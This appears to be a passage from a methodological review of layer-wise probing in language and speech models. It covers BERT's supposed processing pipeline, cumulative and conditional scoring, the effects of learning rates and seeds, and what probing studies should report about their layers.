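They ran it on BERT-base with the same ten tasks, using 20 random seeds and recording 30 passes through the training data for each. The layer with the most weight correlated moderately with the three groups ($\tau = 0.503$), and hardly at all without the surface tasks ($\tau = 0.134$). They describe the correlation as more robust because it draws on 600 results per task. But those results share one frozen model and the same data, and successive passes belong to the same training run. The additional results reduce the noise for each task, but there are still ten tasks.

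The favoured layer varied from sentence to sentence. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense, and exceeded one layer in six of the ten tasks. This spread also varied with the seed. In the task about swapped neighbouring words, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another, and only the first run had a group of sentences whose favoured layer was 12. In one run for the odd-word task, the average weights took about 15 passes to settle.

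The attention over tokens was much steadier. For nine tasks, the probe usually concentrated on the same token at every layer, and the token made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. For tree depth, however, the probe gave more weight to prepositions at low layers (3.2 on average) and to nouns at higher ones (7.3). Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that information about parts of speech, a single level of the pipeline, can occupy different layers.

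It is less clear how much of this concerns BERT. BERT was frozen and the test sentences stayed the same, so a difference between two seeds must come from the probe. This difference shows that attention weights are noisy, which undermines both the centre of gravity and GridLoc's own findings about layers. Differences between sentences may be real, but in a single run weight can shift between similar layers without much effect on the predictions.

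Training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the same loss as the rest of the probe, so they can overfit too. Niu and colleagues' defence of the weights, that they escape overfitting because they are not what training optimises, is therefore unconvincing. The pipeline order is weak in the weights but strong in the cumulative scores, so someone who trusts the scores more could read the same reanalysis as support for Tenney and colleagues.

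### Distance between the marked words

Another explanation for the order is that some tasks require a probe to connect words that are further apart. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the expected-layer results on BERT-base and then grouped the test examples by context length. Context length is the length of the span for tasks with one span, and the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one for tasks with two.

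The expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations rose as longer examples were included. Differences in context length can therefore reverse a comparison between tasks. Within every range of context lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But dependencies had a higher expected layer when all their examples had context lengths of nine or more and all the entity examples had lengths of three to five.

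Some invented numbers show how this happens, assuming that short and long examples have the same total gain:

| Task | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of short examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 3.0 | 6.0 | 90% | 3.3 |
| Dependencies | 2.5 | 5.5 | 30% | 4.6 |

Dependencies are half a layer lower in both columns and 1.3 layers higher overall, because most of their examples are long.

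To remove the effect, Slobodkin and colleagues give both tasks the same distribution of context lengths. If $c$ is a range of lengths and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the tasks, the adjusted difference is

$$\sum_c \big(E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1]\big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

where $E[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task $t$ on examples in that range, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of the first task's examples in it. For one pair of tasks, the adjustment made the difference more than 50 times as large, a change of 1.24 layers. In another case it reduced the difference by 86%, and some pairs changed places.

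By varying the mix of lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues obtained 196 different rankings of their seven tasks. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so the results still exclude 96% of them. Many of the 196 also require unnatural datasets, such as one in which every dependency is long. The finding mainly changes how the order of the tasks is explained. Coreference may have a high expected layer because pronouns are often far from the names they refer to, and a short-distance coreference example may need no more depth than a long-distance syntactic one.

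### Layers that add and lose information

Cumulative scoring can reveal a contribution that single-layer probes miss. De Vries and colleagues tested this on Dutch with two 12-layer models, the monolingual BERTje and the multilingual mBERT. They used six datasets covering four tasks: part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling, entity labelling and coreference. For each layer, they trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a learned weighted average of that layer and all those below it.

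In some cases, adding a layer raised the cumulative score even though that layer alone scored worse than the one before it. Suppose a probe on layer 6 labels 95 of 100 words correctly. A probe on layer 7 gets two more words right but three others wrong, so it scores 94. A probe that uses both layers could get up to 97. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the model discards some information to make room for new information. A curve of single-layer scores shows only the net effect of these gains and losses.

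Most gains came in the earlier layers and stopped towards the top. A few gains near the top were negative, which De Vries and colleagues interpreted as overfitting. Negative gains make the expected layer unreliable.

For both parts of speech and dependencies, the weight curves were almost the same on Wikipedia articles as on news text. The weights also changed smoothly from layer to layer, although the probe has no information about the layers' order. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adds and removes useful information gradually, but redundancy between neighbouring layers would also produce smooth curves. The weights always peaked earlier in mBERT than in BERTje, so the same task peaked at different depths even in two models of the same design.

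Overall, the Dutch models followed roughly the order reported for English, but in part-of-speech tagging the pattern across layers differed by word class. De Vries and colleagues compared the 13 single-layer probes for each model on one dataset. All 26 probes tagged 85% of the words correctly, so the researchers studied the other 1,720, which at least one probe got wrong. Accuracy on closed classes such as determiners and pronouns improved until about layer 6 and then mostly stayed level. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers, while accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns.

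The label that probes gave a single word could also change more than once between layers. In one sentence, the probes on BERTje mislabelled the conjunction "maar" ("but") as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10, but labelled it correctly at the other layers. In a pipeline, the tagger would have labelled the word once, and later steps would have used that label. BERT may be unusual in this respect. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that the neurons most useful for a task are spread over all of BERT's layers, whereas in the other models it examined they come from fewer layers.

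### Measuring each layer against the one before

If a pipeline is a series of stages that each add something, its stages should be located where information appears, however long it remains readable afterwards. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore adapted conditional probing so that the baseline is the previous layer instead of layer 0:

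$$g_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}([h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{\ell-1})$$

They set negative gains to zero and divided each gain by the total, which gives every layer a share of the total gain. Unlike cumulative scoring, this method counts information as new if the previous layer lacked it, even if a still earlier layer had it.

They tested 12-layer BERT models for seven languages with two pairs of tasks, in which one task should need deeper processing than the other. One pair was tagging words with their most frequent part of speech and tagging words that have a less common one. The other was finding the word that a given word depends on (its parent in the syntax tree) and finding the parent's parent. These are averages over the seven models:

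| Task | Best single layer | Layer with the largest gain | Share of gain from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less common tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the middle of the model, but most of the gain comes by layer 3. Setting negative gains to zero probably understates how much of the gain comes this early, because random increases in the upper layers still count towards those layers' share.

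Only one of the pairs follows the order a pipeline would predict. Grandparents get a smaller share of their gain from the early layers than parents do, as expected. Accuracy on less common tags peaks at a deeper layer than accuracy on the most frequent tags, but its largest gain comes earlier. A probe on layer 0 does poorly on words with less common tags, and accuracy improves as soon as a layer brings in context. Whether these tags come "later" depends on whether the researcher looks for the layer with the most information or the layer that added the most.

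Kunz and Kuhlmann also compared the early layers' shares and found no ordering that held across all seven models. The study can't show why, because the models differ in training data as well as language, and it used only 1,000 training sentences per language. But this variation does make an order found in one English model a poor basis for a claim about transformers in general.

### Tests on newer models

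Researchers now apply the pipeline view to models newer than BERT. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the emerging consensus that large language models analyze syntax first and then process semantics. Its own results, from comparing the geometry of the models' vectors, only partly confirm this view.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested a smaller part of the pipeline claim on 25 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained separate probes on each layer to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, which is "walk" for both "walk" and "walked") and its inflection, such as tense or number. For English, linear probes predicted the lemma with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and were less accurate in later ones. Accuracy fell most in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from 0.9 to 0.3. Accuracy for inflection stayed between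 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer of every model.

The fall for lemmas agrees with the idea that word identity is easiest to read near the bottom. The flat line for inflection fits a pipeline less well, since a grammatical property that is equally readable at every layer doesn't belong to any particular stage. But a single-layer probe can't distinguish a property that each layer computes afresh from one that is readable from the word's ending at layer 0 and that the residual stream then carries upwards. Cumulative scoring could help, because later layers would add almost nothing to the score for a property already readable at layer 0. Li and Subramani did not use it, and they did not test semantic roles or coreference, the tasks on which the claim about the upper half of the pipeline depends.

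## What a probing study should report about its layers

A flat curve of single-layer scores, like the one Li and Subramani found for inflection, shows that a probe can read a property at every layer, but it does not show which layer computed the property. The same scores can support one claim but not another, so what a study should report depends on what it claims.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

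A study that claims context adds information should report a score for layer 0, the embedding layer, from the same model and the same kind of probe. In the morphology study by Acs and colleagues, probes on the weighted average of all layers reached 90.4% accuracy for mBERT and 91.8% for XLM-R. XLM-R gains more than mBERT over fastText, a separate set of static vectors that scored 83.3% (8.5 points against 7.1). But XLM-R also has the better embedding layer, at 82.2% against 80%. The two models gain about the same over their own embeddings: 9.6 points for XLM-R and 10.4 for mBERT, or 54% and 52% of the remaining error. XLM-R's lead may therefore come from its embeddings rather than from better use of context.

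A study that claims to find where a model represents something should report the probe's score at every layer. A learned weighted average of the layers can't replace these scores, because its weights correspond to them only loosely. The study should also name the probe's training data, because the layer where a model appears to represent lying, for example, depends on which examples of lying the probe learned from. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* lists ten lie-detection probes for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and their layers range from 18 to 36.

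A study that claims training put information in a certain layer should also report the probe's scores across the layers of an untrained copy. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probed six models of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain. In one model, the probe's AUROC was 0.202 higher at an early stage than at the output. A copy with random weights produced a similar curve, so the early peak came from the architecture.

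A study that compares models should use the same input scheme for each model, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second scheme. The two could be a single layer chosen on validation data and a learned weighted average of layers. If the models rank differently under the two schemes, the study should report both results and not name a winner. Settings tuned on one model can also favour that model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives an unusually complete description of its probe, which is logistic regression with a penalty of 0.0001, applied to the average of all tokens at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B. For the other models, the study kept the type of probe and the averaging, and tuned only the layer. This is consistent, but the settings may still suit the 70B model best.

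A detector's layer should be chosen on data separate from the test set. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detection, argues that reported scores should come from one fixed layer because a deployed detector runs on one. ESLD picks that layer by averaging validation results over all its train-test splits. A data source held out in one split can be used for training in another, so this method may reintroduce a little selection bias.

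### Details that change the result

Studies often leave out the following details, although each can change a score or what it means:

- Whether the input includes layer 0. If it does, the probe always has the word itself to fall back on.
- How the study numbers layers. "Layer 20" is the output of the 20th layer in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which counts from one and skips the embeddings. For Odonnat and colleagues, who count from zero, it is the output of the 21st.
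- The reading point inside a block, because vectors from different steps of the same layer give different scores.
- Normalisation, because layers with long vectors otherwise dominate an average.
- Penalties on weights. A penalty on the probe's weights limits overfitting, and one on the layer weights can make them look nearly equal.
- The size of the probe, because a large one can memorise labels.
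- The rule for ending training, because it can create a gain out of nothing. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) tested cases in which one probe's additional inputs held no new information. Selecting checkpoints by accuracy led to 50 false detections in 120 tests, whereas selecting them by a score that also judges the probabilities led to none.
- The number of random seeds and what they change. In some of the datasets that Jeon and colleagues used, each seed drew a new split of the subjects. In others the split was fixed, so a probe on a pretrained model gave the same score every time, and an error bar of zero would have been meaningless.
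- How the researchers chose the layer. Choosing it by test score raised the peak in the EEG study by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191.

A study can even get the order of its layers wrong. *The Reference Matters* (2026) concerns methods that predict facts about a network from the weights of one of its layers. It reports that an earlier study numbered the layers in the alphabetical order of the code repository's listing, not the order in which the network runs them. In an alphabetical list, "layer 10" comes before "layer 2", so layers with consecutive numbers can come from quite different depths.

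A validation set doesn't settle the choice of layer if several layers score about the same. In one EEG case, two runs picked different stages because the validation scores were nearly tied. The advantage of pretrained over random weights was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other. Publishing the whole curve lets readers see when scores are this close. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* also states that it takes the earlier layer in an exact tie.

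### One name for different methods

Studies use the name "learned weighted average" for averages over different sets of layers. Choenni and Shutova (2020), in *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, probed four multilingual models for properties of whole languages, such as whether a language has definite articles. They left layer 0 out of the average because one of the models, LASER, has embeddings of a different size from its other layers, but they included it in their single-layer plots. Acs and colleagues included layer 0 in their average, so mBERT has 13 layer weights in their study and 12 in Choenni and Shutova's.

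Including layer 0 changes the summary statistics. With equal weights, mBERT's centre of gravity is 6.5 without layer 0 and 6.0 with it, even though the model is the same. Leaving out layer 0 can also shift weight to layer 1, the nearest remaining source of information about the word itself. Choenni and Shutova found that the probes for LASER and for XLM, another model they studied, relied almost entirely on the first layers. Their single-layer scores are also higher for the lower layers, so the weights aren't the only evidence for this finding.

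The two studies also differ in how they pool tokens and in the size of their probes. Choenni and Shutova averaged all the tokens of a sentence and used a probe with 100 hidden units, while Acs and colleagues took the last fragment of one word and used a probe with 50.

Software defaults can hide further differences. By default, the speech-processing toolkit SpeechBrain does not normalise layers before taking their weighted average (documentation by Zaiem and Moumen, 2023, *speechbrain.integrations.huggingface.weighted_ssl module*). Skipping this step may do little harm to the scores, but it matters to anyone who interprets the weights.

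The page also gives conflicting defaults for whether the speech model stays frozen. The function's signature sets `freeze=False`, but the description says the default is true. If the signature is right, a researcher who trusts the description will train the speech model together with the classifier, and the result won't be a probing result. A paper should therefore state the values it used instead of writing "default settings".

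A study should report how it used the layers even when it names a benchmark, because the method can differ between tasks in the same benchmark. SUPERB usually takes a weighted sum of layers, but for finding a spoken phrase in a collection of recordings, it uses a single layer chosen on development data. The matching algorithm for that task has no trainable parts, so it can't learn the weights.

### Learning rates and rankings

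Two studies can even use the same input and still rank models differently because they trained the classifiers at different learning rates. These are the full speaker-identification results that Yang and colleagues reported with a weighted sum of layers, including the Large models and a higher rate:

| Learning rate | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base | wav2vec 2.0 Large | HuBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
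| 0.1 | failed | 81.42% | failed | failed |
| 0.01 | 74.28% | 81.01% | 84.38% | 86.94% |
| 0.001 | 75.18% | 70.09% | 86.15% | 90.33% |
| 0.0001 (default) | 66.72% | 67.37% | 82.71% | 86.94% |

The ranking of the two Base models reverses between rates of 0.01 and 0.001. With each model at its best rate, HuBERT Base leads by 6.2 points.

The ranking doesn't always reverse. HuBERT Large leads wav2vec 2.0 Large at all three rates at which both could be trained, and HuBERT leads in both sizes on classifying the intent of a command, at both rates in the paper's table. But a reader who has results for only one rate can't tell whether the ranking would reverse at another. A study should report the range it searched as well as the rate it chose. HuBERT Base did best at 0.1, the highest rate Yang and colleagues tried, so a higher rate might have done better. The study should use validation data to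 choose the rate, for the same reason it should use them to choose the layer.

The size of a gap between two models' scores is also a poor guide to whether the gap is real. On the phrase-finding task, a 1.22-point difference between wav2vec 2.0 Large and Data2vec Large was statistically significant, but a 1.53-point difference between wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large was not. Yang and colleagues recommend a significance test before ranking models. If researchers publish the prediction for each test example, others can run the significance test later.

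### A reporting table for an invented study

The study below is invented, including its models and all its numbers. It compares how easily a probe can tell, from each of two language models, whether a noun is the subject of its verb.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claims | Model B scores higher than model A; context adds information in both |
| Models | A: 24 layers, width 1,024. B: 36 layers, width 2,048. Exact versions given |
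| Numbering | 0 is the embedding layer, 1 the output of the first transformer layer |
| Reading point | Residual stream at the end of each layer, before the final normalisation |
| Token | Last fragment of the noun |
| Inputs | Every layer separately; learned weighted average of all layers, including 0 |
| Normalisation | Each layer standardised with the mean and standard deviation of the training data |
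| Probe | Linear, with 2,050 weights and offsets for A and 4,098 for B; the average adds 26 for A and 38 for B |
| Penalties | On squared probe weights, strength chosen on validation data; none on layer weights |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.1 searched for each model; 0.001 chosen for A, 0.01 for B |
| End of training | Checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
| Data | 20,000 training, 2,000 validation and 10,000 test nouns; no noun in two sets |
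| Choice of layer | Highest validation accuracy, ties to the lower layer: 13 for A, 20 for B |
| Seeds | Five, changing the probe's starting weights and the order of examples, but not the data split |
| Published files | Score of every layer; prediction for every test noun |

The invented results are:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Chosen layer | 88.0% | 90.0% |
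| Top layer | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 89.0% | 90.5% |

B does better than A with both planned inputs, and both models do far better than their own embeddings, so the results support the two claims. At the top layer, A does better. The researchers need no extra experiments to get this number because they probed every layer, and it lets readers compare the study with older ones that used only the top layer.

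### Comparing studies that used different inputs

No correction factor can convert a last-layer score into a weighted-sum score, because the difference between the two varies by model. In Yang and colleagues' speaker identification results, switching from the last layer to a weighted sum of layers adds 0.6 points for a small model called APC and 29.6 points for wav2vec 2.0 Base. As a result, APC scores 14.2 points higher than wav2vec 2.0 Base with the last layer but 14.8 points lower with the weighted sum.

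Some comparisons are still possible if the studies share the test data, the measure and the type of probe. If one study published every layer's score and the other used only the top layer, readers can compare the two top layers. Otherwise, they can consider which model was tested under easier conditions. Suppose model A scores 88% with only its top layer, and model B scores 85% with a weighted average of all its layers. B had the advantage, because the average could have put all its weight on the top layer. A would therefore probably score higher if both models used the same input, whichever it was. If B had scored 91%, its lead could have come entirely from using more layers.

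The argument can fail because training doesn't always find the best weights. In the speech comparisons, the weighted sum sometimes did worse than the last layer, though never by more than 1.7 points, so a three-point lead is reasonably safe, unlike a one-point lead.

When the data or the probes differ as well, readers can compare only the patterns within each study, such as whether the middle layers beat the top one. Layer weights are risky even for this purpose. Choenni and Shutova measured how far the weights were from equal by their divergence $D$, and Acs and colleagues by their entropy $H$. The two are easy to convert. For $n$ layers, with both in bits,

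$$D = \log_2 n - H$$

so the lowest entropy that Acs and colleagues found, 3.62 bits for 13 weights, is a divergence of only 0.08 bits. Both studies found fairly even weights for mBERT. But the single-layer scores were stable across the layers in Choenni and Shutova's study, while in the other they rose by about ten points. The similar weights would have suggested an agreement that the single-layer scores don't support.

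### Published guidelines and the cost of following them

Recent guidelines cover some of these points. Barez and colleagues set out six standards for probing. They say studies should report control tasks, keep probes simple, test whether the model uses the information, show the trend across layers as well as the peak, distinguish encoding from causation, and repeat the work with other seeds and data splits. Only the standard on showing the trend concerns layers directly, and none covers how to combine, number or normalise layers. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes a more general checklist for interpretability research, which calls for a reason for each key design choice and for error bars with an explanation of what variation they capture.

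Jeon and colleagues propose four practices that come closest to what a layer study needs. They ask researchers to report results for an untrained copy of the model and a simple baseline, and to choose the layer on validation data and publish the full curve. They also ask researchers to state what the seeds vary, and to treat scores from a shared procedure as a minimum for each model instead of a final ranking. The simple baseline for EEG is signal strength in five frequency bands, and for a language model it can be layer 0.

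Jeon and colleagues argue that none of this needs new data or much computing power, which is about right for small probes on text. One pass through the model produces the vectors of every layer, so the main requirements are storage and many short training runs. With 36 layers of width 4,096, the vectors for 100,000 labelled tokens take up about 30 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Testing whether the model uses the information takes more computation. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a sweep of probes as needing little computation and a sweep of interventions as needing a lot, and recommends using the probes to decide where to intervene first.

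Probing every layer takes more compute when the classifier is itself a large network, so Yang and colleagues tested only every second layer, on five of their 15 tasks. In such cases, scores for evenly spaced layers are a sensible compromise if the study lists the layers it skipped.

A long checklist carries a different risk, which is that researchers may fill it in without thinking and readers may take a full table for good evidence. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn of this false sense of rigour in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They call for guidelines that set minimal requirements and leave the rest flexible, and cite as a precedent MIAME, a 2001 standard for reporting microarray experiments in biology. They also describe a case where, without a standard, two peer-reviewed papers reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper showed that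 both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable.

Most entries in the table above take one line to report and require no computing. Disclosing that a choice was made after seeing results is just as easy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chose the settings for its sweep on two seeds and scored them on a third, but it states that the researchers picked the setting for its main analysis after examining the sweep. Readers therefore know that the probe's 83.1% accuracy at that setting may be slightly too high.
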